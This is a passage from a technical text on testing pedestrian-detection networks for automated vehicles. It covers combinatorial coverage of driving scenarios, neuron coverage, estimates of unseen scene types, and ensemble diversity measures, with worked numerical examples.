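Most lists start from the operational design domain (ODD). ISO 34503, the standard for describing ODDs, groups conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). A widely used scenario model divides them more finely, into six layers: the road, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information such as radio messages to the car. To count combinations, the team turns each entry into an attribute with a fixed set of values. Rainfall, for example, might be "none", "light" or "heavy", with boundaries in millimetres per hour.

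One ODD can produce several lists, depending on the software they are for. Abrecht and colleagues note that a description for planning software can ignore visual appearance, while one for camera perception needs illumination, colour and texture. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) models a child crossing in front of a car at a junction. The model's attributes include time of day, rain, road reflections, shadows and the child's contrast with the background. Traffic experts and vision experts can build their parts separately and then merge them.

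No scenario list can specify every detail down to the pixels, so Abrecht and colleagues recommend recording in many real situations, where unspecified details vary by chance. Test tracks and simulators offer less of this variation.

### Pairs, triples and full combinations

Suppose a team describes its scenes with five attributes:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog |
| Light | Day, dusk, night |
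| Road | Straight, junction |
| Occlusion | Visible, partly hidden, mostly hidden |
| Pedestrian | Adult, child, wheelchair user, adult with pushchair |

There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 216 full combinations. Covering all of them is feasible here, but the number multiplies with every new attribute. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, therefore counts smaller combinations. Weather and light form 3 × 3 = 9 value pairs, such as "fog, dusk". The ten possible pairs of attributes together give

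9 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 6 + 8 + 12 = 89 value pairs.

A scene has one value for each attribute, so it covers ten of these pairs at once. For combinations of *t* values, the coverage of a dataset *D* is

*CC*ₜ(*D*) = |*D*ₜ| ÷ |*U*ₜ|,

where |*D*ₜ| is the number of different *t*-value combinations that occur in the dataset and |*U*ₜ| is the number the list allows, excluding impossible ones. With *t* = 2 the result is pairwise coverage. These 12 scenes achieve 100%:

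| Scene | Pedestrian | Occlusion | Weather | Light | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adult | Visible | Clear | Day | Junction |
| 2 | Adult | Partly hidden | Rain | Dusk | Junction |
| 3 | Adult | Mostly hidden | Fog | Night | Straight |
| 4 | Child | Visible | Rain | Night | Junction |
| 5 | Child | Partly hidden | Fog | Day | Straight |
| 6 | Child | Mostly hidden | Clear | Dusk | Straight |
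| 7 | Wheelchair user | Visible | Fog | Dusk | Straight |
| 8 | Wheelchair user | Partly hidden | Clear | Night | Junction |
| 9 | Wheelchair user | Mostly hidden | Rain | Day | Straight |
| 10 | Adult with pushchair | Visible | Clear | Night | Straight |
| 11 | Adult with pushchair | Partly hidden | Rain | Day | Straight |
| 12 | Adult with pushchair | Mostly hidden | Fog | Dusk | Junction |

No smaller set would do, because there are 12 pairs of pedestrian and occlusion and each scene contains only one of them.

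Yet the set has no wheelchair user who is mostly hidden at dusk, the combination that caused the missed detection in the earlier example. The three pairs in that combination appear only in separate scenes. Scene 7 has a wheelchair user at dusk, scene 9 has one who is mostly hidden, and scenes 6 and 12 show other people mostly hidden at dusk. The 12 scenes contain 118 of the 261 possible triples (45%) and 12 of the 216 full combinations (6%).

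Collecting more data does not necessarily close the gap. A team could record 210 of the 216 full combinations thousands of times each and still miss the six that contain this triple. Its dataset would have full pairwise coverage and 99.6% coverage of triples.

Pairwise testing became popular because it works well for ordinary software. Gladisch and colleagues cite case studies, including spacecraft and medical software, in which many errors came from a single input or from two inputs interacting. Errors in vision networks can depend on more than two attributes. ICCV Daily (2023) describes a search method that found an image classifier failing systematically on rear views of small orange minivans in front of snowy forests, which is a combination of five attributes (view, size, colour, vehicle type and background). If each attribute had four values, 16 images could cover all 160 pairs of values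 but only 16 of the 1,024 full combinations.

### Weights and projection coverage

Pairwise coverage treats a combination as covered after one image. In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) let experts ask for more images of important conditions. The experts give each value a weight, and the number of images required for a combination is normally the product of its weights. The *k*-projection coverage is then

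Σ min(*n*ᶜ, *r*ᶜ) ÷ Σ *r*ᶜ,

where the sums run over every possible combination *c* of *k* values, *n*ᶜ is the number of images that contain it and *r*ᶜ is the number required. Taking the minimum prevents a surplus of one combination from hiding a shortage of another.

If wheelchair users have a weight of 3, dusk a weight of 2 and everything else a weight of 1, the team needs six images of wheelchair users at dusk. The total requirement for pairs rises from 89 to 125. The 12 scenes supply 94 of these, so their coverage falls from 100% to 75%.

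With 20 attributes of three values each, there are about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. (Cheng and colleagues print 10,260 for the triples, apparently because they left out a factor of three.) Finding the smallest set of scenes that covers them is still difficult. Cheng and colleagues prove that, for triples, even deciding whether one new scene can raise coverage by a given amount is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

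Cheng and colleagues' prototype for testing a detector of vehicles ahead therefore adds one scene at a time. They described scenes by weather, road curvature, number of lanes, current lane, and whether there was a vehicle ahead or an oncoming one. This gives 69 possible pairs of values, excluding combinations such as a one-lane road with the car in the second lane. Starting from five images, an optimiser repeatedly picked a scene that would add as many uncovered pairs as possible, and a simulator rendered it. Six new images covered all the remaining pairs. Cheng and colleagues did not report the detector's errors, and 11 images would have been too few for a useful estimate. The experiment shows that a team can automate the search for gaps, and that full pairwise coverage can require as few as 11 images.

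### Measuring the coverage of driving datasets

Gladisch and colleagues at Bosch tried the method on larger models. Their junction scenario has ten attributes and 11,520 full combinations, which fall to 9,216 under the rule that a wet or icy street always produces reflections. An open-source tool found 21 test scenes that cover all 321 remaining pairs. Covering all triples took 73 scenes. The team's eight existing scenarios covered 54.5% of the pairs, and 15 more covered the rest.

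They also drew scenes at random to imitate unplanned driving. Over 100 repetitions, sets of 21 random scenes missed about 28 pairs on average, and sets of 50 missed about three. Even sets of 100 sometimes missed one or two. Real driving would probably miss more, because the experiment did not make rain or darkness rarer than the alternatives.

Real datasets are harder to assess because they rarely record such attributes. For Cityscapes, a public dataset of street scenes, Gladisch and colleagues used the labelled object classes instead. They treated each of the 34 classes as an attribute with two values, present or absent, which gives 2,244 pairs of values. The training images covered 89.8% of these pairs and the validation images 82.9%. A larger driving dataset, A2D2, covered 96.4% of the 2,812 pairs for its 38 classes.

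Most of the gaps in the Cityscapes training images have little to do with safety. Three of the classes, including the recording car itself, are either present in every image or absent from every image. Such a class can form at most half of the possible presence-absence pairs with any other class, so these three account for at least 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs. A more meaningful gap is that none of the validation images shows a tunnel. But the object classes don't include weather, light or occlusion, so a dataset recorded only on dry days could score just as well.

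The coverage percentage also depends on how it is defined. Simos, Kleine and colleagues define a stricter version in *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*, which counts a pair of attributes only if all its possible value combinations are present. In A2D2, 602 of the 703 pairs meet this condition, so coverage would be 86% instead of 96%.

### Comparing training data with the place of use

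A team moving a detector to a new city may care less about a complete list than about what differs between the two places. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced set-difference coverage for such comparisons. For training data *A* and deployment data *B*, it is

*SDCC*ₜ(*B* ∖ *A*) = |*B*ₜ ∖ *A*ₜ| ÷ |*B*ₜ|,

the share of the combinations in *B* that never occur in *A*. Unlike ordinary coverage, it improves as it falls. If the deployment data contain all 89 pairs of the earlier example and the training data have no dusk scenes, 12 pairs are missing and the value is 12 ÷ 89, or 13%. In the other direction it is zero, because every pair in the training data also occurs in deployment. The measure ignores frequency: a pair that appears once a year counts as much as one that appears every day.

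*ATTL* (Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues) describes its use on small satellite images from California, some of which show an aeroplane. The 12 attributes are the mean and variance of each of six colour and brightness measures, and each attribute is divided into three ranges. The count includes only pairs of a range and a label ("plane" or "no plane"), which makes 72.

| | Southern California | Northern California |
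|---|---|---|
| Images | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Pairs covered | 60 of 72 (83%) | 67 of 72 (93%) |
| Pairs absent from the other region | 1 of 60 (2%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

The southern set has about twice as many images but covers fewer pairs. A network trained on it was 98% accurate on southern images and 92% accurate on northern ones, while a network trained on the northern set had no such drop on southern images. This fits the difference in coverage, but it is only one comparison, and the two regions may differ in many ways besides these colour statistics.

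Ahamed and colleagues then added northern images with missing combinations to the southern training set, and compared the result with adding the same number of random northern images. With 879 added images, accuracy on the remaining northern images, averaged over three training runs, was 97.1% for the targeted selection and 96.2% for the random one. But they removed the added images from the test set, so the two networks were tested on different images. If the targeted images were unusually hard, removing them made the test easier. This would account for the whole difference if the error rate were about 11 percentage points higher on the targeted images than on random ones.

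### Whether higher coverage means fewer errors

The most informative experiments deliberately change the coverage and measure the effect. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) report one in their slides *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, using RarePlanes, a dataset of aircraft seen from above. They excluded particular attribute values from the training data and tested whether the detector did worse on images with those values. The effect was statistically clear for landscape type, hour of day and image resolution, but not for camera angle (*p* between 0.24 and 0.64, depending on the performance measure). Season had a significant effect only on recall, the share of aircraft found, and that result (*p* = 0.04) could easily be chance among 15 such tests.

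A driving team could run the same experiment to find out which attributes belong on its list. In this experiment, covering every camera angle would have taken effort without a demonstrable benefit. However, the *p*-values do not measure how many more aircraft the detector missed, so the team could not use them to decide how much effort to put into the other attributes.

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, looked for a more general relationship in six tabular datasets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They compared the set-difference coverage of correctly and incorrectly classified examples and found a difference in nearly every case, although its size varied widely between datasets. Transforming the data first so that different classes lay further apart increased the difference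 in 10 of 18 comparisons.

Group size may explain part of this result. Cody and Freeman measured the share of combinations in the training data that were absent from each group of test examples, and a small group will lack many combinations even if its members are ordinary. The wine test sets have about 36 examples, and the best classifier gets about five wrong. Those five will almost inevitably cover fewer combinations than the other 31. Comparing the five with random groups of five correctly classified examples would remove this bias.

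Image data provide a clearer test. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in a paper with the same title as the 2024 slides, trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it uses, and its "autoencoder region". An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They divided the space of compressed images into 25 regions. A test image counts as covered if every pair of its attribute values occurs in the training data.

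| Rotation | Accuracy, all images | Training pairs absent from test data | Test pairs absent from training data | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

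The network did worse on the uncovered images at every rotation. This is the best evidence among these studies that coverage gaps can identify difficult inputs. A safety engineer could use such gaps to assemble a demanding test set before running the network.

Coverage predicted overall accuracy less well. The share of test pairs absent from the training data, the obvious warning sign for a new environment, stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell sharply. Only the reverse measure, the share of training pairs absent from the test data, rose steadily with the errors. Accuracy on covered images also dropped from 96% to 21%, so having every listed pair in the training data gave little protection against rotation. The correlation between coverage and error disappeared when the researchers left out the autoencoder region. A network had derived this attribute from the images, and a person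 listing the properties of a digit would probably not have thought of it.

Greater coverage in the training set had mixed effects. A network trained on digits rotated by 0°, 15° and 30° did better at 30°, 45° and 60° than one trained only at 15°. Accuracy was 85% against 75% on the images that each network's training set covered. But the first network also had 12,000 training images instead of 9,000, and had already trained on one of the test rotations, 30°. In another experiment, further training on only uncovered images brought no improvement at 60° or more. The researchers suggest that these images are edge cases, and that learning them does not help with the average image.

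None of these experiments uses driving scenes, and neither Cheng and colleagues nor Gladisch and colleagues measured how coverage affects a detector's errors. Lanus, Lee and Freeman's results make it plausible that a pedestrian detector would perform worse if its training data lacked a whole lighting condition. But results from digits and satellite images give almost no basis for estimating how many fewer pedestrians a detector would miss if coverage of triples rose from 80% to 95%.

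### Coverage inside the network

Some researchers measure coverage inside the network instead. A neuron is one of the network's calculating units, and it counts as active when its output exceeds a threshold. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test image activates. It requires no labels or list of driving conditions, so a team can compute it automatically. These researchers hope that test sets that activate more neurons will also expose more errors.

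An analogy with software motivates the measure, but the analogy fails in two ways. First, a branch in ordinary code, such as "if speed exceeds 50", corresponds to a situation that an engineer had in mind. Cheng and colleagues point out that nobody can assign a meaning to a single neuron in advance, and that engineers can only try to work out afterwards what it responds to. Second, the stricter software criteria, which require tests of the separate conditions behind each decision, are poorly suited to neural networks. If a network's neurons respond smoothly, it has no branches and almost any test satisfies the criteria. If the neurons switch on and off, there are too many patterns to test, because 100 such neurons have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible patterns.

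Cody and colleagues report that a 2019 paper by Li and co-workers also criticised structural coverage, which is measured inside the network. In initial experiments with natural inputs, Li's team found no correlation between a test set's structural coverage and the number of its inputs that the network misclassified. Cody and colleagues claim that their digit experiment refutes this, arguing that covering the data is equivalent to covering the network's input layer. But they measured coverage of combinations of four image attributes, not of neurons, so their result supports a different kind of coverage and does not refute the finding about neurons. High neuron coverage is therefore weak evidence that a detector has been adequately tested.

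### Estimating what the list leaves out

Coverage figures do not account for scene types that nobody listed, such as someone riding an electric scooter. Good–Turing estimation can estimate how often such scenes will occur, without identifying them, from the types that a team has seen exactly once.

A team that has recorded *N* independent encounters with people on the road can estimate the probability that the next one will be of a new type. It sorts the encounters into types, adding a new type whenever none fits, and counts the types it saw exactly once, *N*₁. The estimate is *N*₁ ÷ *N*. This is also the probability that an encounter taken at random from the record is of a type absent from the rest, because that happens only if the team saw the type exactly once.

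If the team has 10,000 encounters and 12 types that occur once, the estimate is 12 ÷ 10,000, or 0.12%. A fleet of 1,000 cars with 50 encounters each per day would then have about 60 encounters a day of types missing from the record. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about √(*N*₁ + 2*N*₂) ÷ *N*, where *N*₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If eight types were seen twice, the 95% range is about 0.02% to 0.22%, or 8 to 112 such encounters a day.

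The calculation needs several assumptions:

- The encounters are independent. If the team counts frames, a single scooter rider may appear in 30 of them. No type then occurs exactly once, and the estimate drops to zero although the team has learned nothing new.
- The recordings come from the roads, seasons and hours in which the cars will drive, and the mix does not change. Scooters arriving in a city next spring would violate this.
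- Someone recognises a new type as new. If the software that sorts the encounters labels scooter riders as pedestrians, they never enter the count.
- The team keeps the types equally detailed throughout. Splitting "wheelchair user" into ten kinds of wheelchair would raise *N*₁ without any change on the road.

Even when they hold, the result gives the frequency of unseen cases but not their risk. The unseen 0.12% could be harmless costumes or people lying in the road.

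The coupon collector's problem shows how long it takes to complete a list by recording at random. If each draw is equally likely to be any of *K* types, it takes *K* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*) draws on average to see every type. For the 216 full combinations of the earlier example, that is about 1,290 scenes, or six times the minimum, because most of the later draws repeat types already seen. Gladisch and colleagues' random scenes followed the same pattern, covering most pairs quickly and the last few slowly.

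The rarest scenario type determines how long a team must collect data on real roads to record every type. If one encounter in a thousand involves a wheelchair user, 5% take place at dusk and 4% involve someone mostly hidden, and these properties are independent, all three occur together in two encounters per million. A team would need 500,000 encounters on average to record one example, and about 1.5 million for a 95% chance of at least one. Finding none in 10,000 encounters would be unsurprising. If a team finds none in *N* encounters, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true frequency is about 3 ÷ *N*. For 10,000 encounters, that limit is 0.03%, or 150 times the assumed rate.

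*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* quotes Sheila Dow as saying that probability is measurable only if people know both the range of possible outcomes and the structure that generates them. Good–Turing estimation relaxes the first condition because it doesn't need a list of unseen types. It still depends on the second, because it assumes that encounters are independent and come from a stable source, which may not be true in a changing city.

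### Imagination and field data

Critics can object that coverage counts only the scenarios a developer has thought of. A team that has never thought of scooters can reach 100%, and a more careless team will have a shorter list that is easier to cover. The digit experiment gives some support to this objection, because the three attributes that a person could readily name did not predict errors.

A checklist can make the listing less dependent on what a single team thinks of. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* presents CV-HAZOP, a checklist of over 1,000 "visual hazards" (aspects of a scene that could cause difficulty), drawn from a systematic risk analysis of computer vision. A team can use it to look for gaps in an existing dataset. Another option is to take the attributes from a neural network. *CIT4DNN* (2024) applies combinatorial testing to the internal variables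 of an image-generating model to produce varied, rare test inputs. However, people may struggle to interpret these attributes, and the generator learned them from data that could have the same omissions. Teams can also combine changes to the image itself. Kacker and Kuhn (2021) describe testing driving networks by applying several basic transformations at once to a starting image, and Hartung, Botoeva and Koliousis (2026) propose TestifAI, a framework for summarising robustness across such combinations. These tests can reveal interactions between, say, blur and darkness, but the transformations do not add objects missing from the starting image, such as a scooter.

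Abrecht and colleagues note that ISO 21448 requires developers to validate that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor vehicles in operation for new risks as the environment changes. When monitoring reveals something unexpected, the team adds a value or an attribute to the scenario model and measures coverage again. The extra work can be modest. Gladisch and colleagues added a sixteenth attribute, road-surface friction, to a road model that had 15 attributes and 420 pairwise tests. Restoring full coverage took 63 new tests if all the old ones had normal friction, but usually none if friction had already varied at random in them.

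Field data can correct the list only when somebody notices the surprise, and nothing prompts a car to upload a scene that its network confidently gets wrong. A team can reduce this problem by also uploading encounters at random and having people who did not write the list describe what they see. If they review 2,000 encounters and find 30 with a relevant feature that the list cannot express, the list fails to describe about 1.5% of encounters, regardless of the coverage figure.

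## What ensemble diversity is and how it is measured

No list of driving scenes is complete, so developers often add a second network to detect what the first one misses. The second network helps only if it succeeds on some of the inputs where the first fails. Engineers call this property diversity, but they also use the word for differences in design, weights (the networks' parameters), predictions or errors in general. Two networks can differ in design, weights and predictions and still miss the same people.

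### From different designs to different errors

Differences in design are the easiest to document. A developer can record that one network has 50 layers and another 100, or that different teams built them. But both networks may have trained on the same images and learned the same weakness, such as relying on visible legs to recognize a pedestrian.

Differences in weights are an even poorer indication of whether two networks behave differently. If an engineer swaps two neurons in one layer of a trained network, together with all their connections, many parameters change value, but the network still gives the same output for every image.

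Predictions can also differ without any benefit. If one network gives the man in the wheelchair a score of 0.3 and another gives him 0.1, both networks miss him because both scores are below the threshold of 0.5. Mutual information, which teams use to choose images for labelling, measures differences of this kind. It does not use labels, so it cannot show which network is right.

Only differences in errors directly affect safety, because a second network protects the man only if it detects him when the first does not. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, give an example of three classifiers that decide by majority vote. Two are always right and one is always wrong, so the majority is always right. An entropy measure that runs from 0 to 1 gives this team a 1, the maximum diversity. If a copy of the bad classifier replaces one of the good ones, the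 majority is always wrong, but the measure still gives 1.

Whether simultaneous errors are identical also matters, as *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reports from studies of character recognition. Comparing two classifiers reveals an error if one reads a "3" as an "8" and the other reads it as a "5", but not if both read it as an "8". Two detectors that miss the same pedestrian always make identical errors, because neither reports anything at that place.

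### Ways to make the members differ

Developers have several ways to create diversity, and each leaves the members with something in common.

| Source of diversity | What developers vary | What the members still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | The starting parameters, and usually the order of the images | Data, labels and architecture |
| Data subsets | The images each member trains on | Gaps in the recordings that the subsets come from |
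| Architecture | The number, size or type of layers | Data and labels |
| Pre-training | The general dataset a member learns from before the driving data | The driving data |
| Input modality | The sensor, such as camera, radar or laser scanner | The scene, and sometimes its labels |
| Diversity term in the loss | A reward for departing from the other members' outputs | Data, labels and usually architecture |

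Random initialisation takes the least effort. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) cites a standard textbook's observation that random starting values are often enough to make networks' errors partly independent. The common procedures for using data subsets are bagging, which gives each member its own random sample of the training data, and boosting, which trains the members one after another and concentrates on examples that earlier members got wrong.

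Developers can also divide the driving task between networks. Bloomfield and colleagues tested this on a small radio-controlled car. One network classified each image as a straight or a corner, then passed it to a network specialised in that part of the track. Initial offline tests showed a significant improvement over a single network. However, the first network sometimes selected the wrong specialised network, a type of failure that a single network does not have.

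None of these methods guarantees that the members of an ensemble will make different errors on a particular kind of input. For example, a laser scanner does not depend on daylight, but it can still miss the same man as the camera if the two sensors sit close together on the car and a van hides him from both.

### The ambiguity decomposition

For numerical estimates, such as the distance to a pedestrian, there is an exact relation between the members' differences and the ensemble's error. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it in the mid-1990s. Let *m* networks give estimates *q*ᵢ of a true value *y*, and let *q̄* be their average, which the ensemble outputs. Each member's error has two parts:

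*q*ᵢ − *y* = (*q*ᵢ − *q̄*) + (*q̄* − *y*).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives

(1/*m*) Σ (*q*ᵢ − *y*)² = (1/*m*) Σ (*q*ᵢ − *q̄*)² + 2(*q̄* − *y*) × (1/*m*) Σ (*q*ᵢ − *q̄*) + (*q̄* − *y*)².

The middle term is zero because the deviations from an average always sum to zero. Rearranging the rest gives the ambiguity decomposition:

(*q̄* − *y*)² = (1/*m*) Σ (*q*ᵢ − *y*)² − (1/*m*) Σ (*q*ᵢ − *q̄*)².

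The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their estimates around the ensemble's average, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres away and three networks estimate 18, 20 and 25 metres. Their average is 21, so the ensemble's squared error is 1. The members' squared errors are 4, 0 and 25, with an average of 9.67. Their squared distances from 21 are 9, 1 and 16, with an average of 8.67. Subtracting 8.67 from 9.67 gives the ensemble's squared error of 1.

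Because the spread is never negative, the ensemble cannot do worse than its average member. It can still do worse than its best member, as it does here, because one network was exactly right. A larger spread does not always help, as two variations on the example show.

| Estimates (true distance 20 m) | Average squared error of members | Spread | Squared error of ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 20, 25 | 9.67 | 8.67 | 1 |
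| 14, 20, 29 | 39 | 38 | 1 |
| 23, 25, 30 | 44.67 | 8.67 | 36 |

With estimates of 14, 20 and 29 metres, the spread more than quadruples, but the members' error rises by the same amount, so the ensemble is no more accurate. With 23, 25 and 30 metres, every estimate is five metres higher than in the original example. The spread is unchanged, but the ensemble places the pedestrian six metres too far away, an error that developers cannot detect from the spread. Developers can compute the spread from unlabelled images, which makes it convenient to monitor. A large spread guarantees a large average error among the members, but that error can also be large when the spread is small.

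Krogh and Vedelsby tried to increase the spread in an experiment with five small networks and 200 training examples of a simple square wave. They held back a different group of examples from each network, which made the training sets differ but left each network with less to learn from. Over 12 runs, holding back 40 examples per network gave about the same average ensemble error as holding back none. In other set-ups the error rose or fell, so they could not say when the method would help. In *Learning with ensembles*, Sollich and Krogh analysed a simple linear model and found that large ensembles benefit from members that overfit, meaning that they learn accidental details of their training data, even though this makes each member weaker on its own.

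Developers can also put the trade-off into the loss. In negative correlation learning, one form of the loss for member *i* is

(*q*ᵢ − *y*)² − *λ*(*q*ᵢ − *q̄*)²,

where *λ* sets the reward for departing from the average. *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods* connects this technique to Krogh and Vedelsby's result. If *λ* is 0, the members train separately. If *λ* is 1, their average loss equals the ensemble's squared error, so the procedure in effect trains them as one large network. Above 1, two members can lower the loss indefinitely by moving apart in opposite directions, although their average does not improve.

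Wood and colleagues extend the decomposition from a single input to the expected result over many training runs:

expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity.

Noise is the part of the error that no model could remove. Bias is the error that remains in a training procedure's typical prediction, and variance measures how much individual runs scatter around that prediction. For members of the same type, diversity cannot exceed the average variance, and combining them leaves the bias unchanged. If a procedure produces networks that estimate 26 metres on average when the true distance is 20, a thousand of them will still average about 26. Combining members of different types can reduce the bias, because their typical errors may partly cancel.

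Maximising diversity is a poor goal, as an experiment on handwritten digits by Wood and colleagues shows. They compared ensembles of networks that had 20 internal neurons each to ensembles of networks that had 100. The smaller networks were considerably more diverse, but the ensemble of larger networks performed better because its members were more accurate.

### What changes for classification

The ambiguity decomposition applies to squared error and a simple average. A detector also has to decide whether a pedestrian is present, and safety engineers count its wrong decisions. When networks decide by majority vote, disagreement between them can help or harm. If two of three networks detect a pedestrian, their average error is 1/3 and the vote's error is 0. If only one detects her, the average error is 2/3 and the vote's error is 1. The networks disagree equally in both cases, but voting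 lowers the error by 1/3 in the first and raises it by 1/3 in the second.

Wood and colleagues prove that this dependence on the correct answer is unavoidable when outputs are scored only as right or wrong. Whatever rule they use to combine the outputs, engineers need labels to calculate the benefit, because disagreement alone is not enough.

When the networks output probabilities and the loss is cross-entropy, an ensemble that averages those probabilities is never worse than its average member, but the size of the reduction in loss still depends on the label. Cross-entropy for one example is −ln of the probability given to the correct class. Suppose two networks give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 that a pedestrian is present, so the ensemble gives 0.6. If a pedestrian is present, the members' average loss is 0.65 and the ensemble's is 0.51, a reduction of 0.14. If nobody is there, the losses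 are 1.33 and 0.92, a reduction of 0.41.

The ensemble can instead use a normalised geometric mean, which amounts to averaging the raw class scores before converting them into probabilities. The gain is then 0.24 whether or not the pedestrian is there, so engineers can calculate it without labels. This makes the geometric mean convenient for analysis, but Wood and colleagues do not claim that it performs better. A lower cross-entropy does not guarantee fewer missed pedestrians, because the planner receives only detections above the confidence threshold.

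### Counting shared errors

To measure differences in errors, engineers run both networks on labelled examples and sort the results into four groups. Suppose networks A and B process images of 1,000 pedestrians. Both find 900, only A finds 40, only B finds 40, and neither finds 20. Let *N*₁₁, *N*₁₀, *N*₀₁ and *N*₀₀ be these four counts and *N* their total. Kuncheva and Whitaker describe four measures for a pair:

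- **Disagreement** is the share of examples that exactly one network gets right, (*N*₁₀ + *N*₀₁) ÷ *N* = 80 ÷ 1,000 = 0.08.
- **Double fault** is the share that both get wrong, *N*₀₀ ÷ *N* = 20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.02.
- The **Q statistic** is (*N*₁₁*N*₀₀ − *N*₀₁*N*₁₀) ÷ (*N*₁₁*N*₀₀ + *N*₀₁*N*₁₀) = 16,400 ÷ 19,600 = 0.84.
- **Error correlation** has the same numerator as Q, divided by √[(*N*₁₁ + *N*₁₀)(*N*₀₁ + *N*₀₀)(*N*₁₁ + *N*₀₁)(*N*₁₀ + *N*₀₀)]. Here it is 16,400 ÷ 56,400 = 0.29.

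Q and the correlation both range from −1 to 1. They are around 0 when the networks' errors are independent and positive when the networks tend to fail on the same examples. The correlation is never farther from 0 than Q.

Each network misses 60 of the 1,000 pedestrians, or 6%. If their errors were independent, they would both miss 6% of 6%, or 3.6 pedestrians. They actually miss 20 together, more than five times as many, so B misses a third of the pedestrians that A misses. Even a correlation of 0.29 makes a large difference when errors are rare.

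The measures can rank pairs of networks very differently. All three pairs below have a disagreement of 0.08.

| Found by both / A only / B only / neither | Double fault | Q | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 40 / 40 / 20 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| 820 / 40 / 40 / 100 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 920 / 40 / 40 / 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.04 |

Disagreement can be the same for a pair that jointly misses 100 people and a pair that jointly misses none. Q exaggerates the second pair's advantage. It is −1 whenever there are no joint misses and each network has errors of its own, but independent networks with these miss rates would jointly miss only 1.6 people on average, and none in about a fifth of such tests. Double fault comes closest to what a safety engineer wants to know, but it mixes diversity with accuracy, since two better networks will usually have fewer joint misses even if their errors are just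 as correlated.

The results also depend on the test set. The 20 joint misses are consistent with a true rate of about 12 to 31 per 1,000, even if every pedestrian is an independent example. The table counts only pedestrians who are present, so false detections need a separate table. In that table, *N*₁₁ has no natural value, because an image has no definite number of places without a pedestrian. This makes Q and correlation arbitrary, so it is simpler to count the false detections that both networks report at the same place.

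For larger ensembles, engineers can average a pairwise measure over all pairs of members or use the "difficulty" measure, which is the variance, across examples, of the share of members that get each example right. Kuncheva and Whitaker illustrate it with seven classifiers that are each right on 60 of 100 examples. If the classifiers are identical, each example gets either seven correct votes or none, the variance is 0.240, and a majority vote is right on 60 examples. If they err independently, the variance is 0.034, and a majority vote would be right on about 71. If their errors fall on different examples as far as possible, the variance is 0.004. Spreading the 420 correct votes as evenly as possible would give every example at least four, so the majority would be right on all 100.

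Correlation also limits how much additional members can help. Kuncheva and Whitaker describe a result by Tumer and Ghosh for classifiers whose probabilities the ensemble averages. With *L* members and a correlation *δ* between the errors in their probabilities, the avoidable part of the classification error falls to a fraction

(1 + *δ*(*L* − 1)) ÷ *L*

of a single member's. If *δ* is 0.3, five members reduce it to 44% and a hundred members to 31%. No number of members brings it below 30%. The derivation assumes, among other things, that a classifier's estimates for different classes are independent, which they are not because the probabilities must sum to one.

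Kuncheva and Whitaker doubt that diversity measures are much help in building real ensembles. In a related study of three-member ensembles on two benchmark datasets, Shipp and Kuncheva found that only two of ten measures, double fault and difficulty, correlated reasonably with majority-vote accuracy. They had expected this, since both measures are indirectly connected to accuracy. A measure's correlation with accuracy does not establish whether it predicts robustness to changed inputs.

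### Why hard inputs make failures coincide

Engineers faced the same problem with ordinary software decades earlier. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why programs written independently do not necessarily fail independently, contrary to what the method's supporters expected.

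They imagine a large population of programmers who could write the program. Let *h*(*x*) be the share of them whose program would fail on input *x*. This number measures how difficult the input is. If a manager chooses two programmers at random, the probability that both programs fail on *x* is *h*(*x*)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, the probability of a joint failure is

mean of *h*² = (mean of *h*)² + variance of *h*.

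If failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would be only (mean of *h*)². The actual probability exceeds this by exactly the variance of difficulty. The same reasoning applies to neural networks if the population consists of all the networks that a training procedure could produce from different random starting values.

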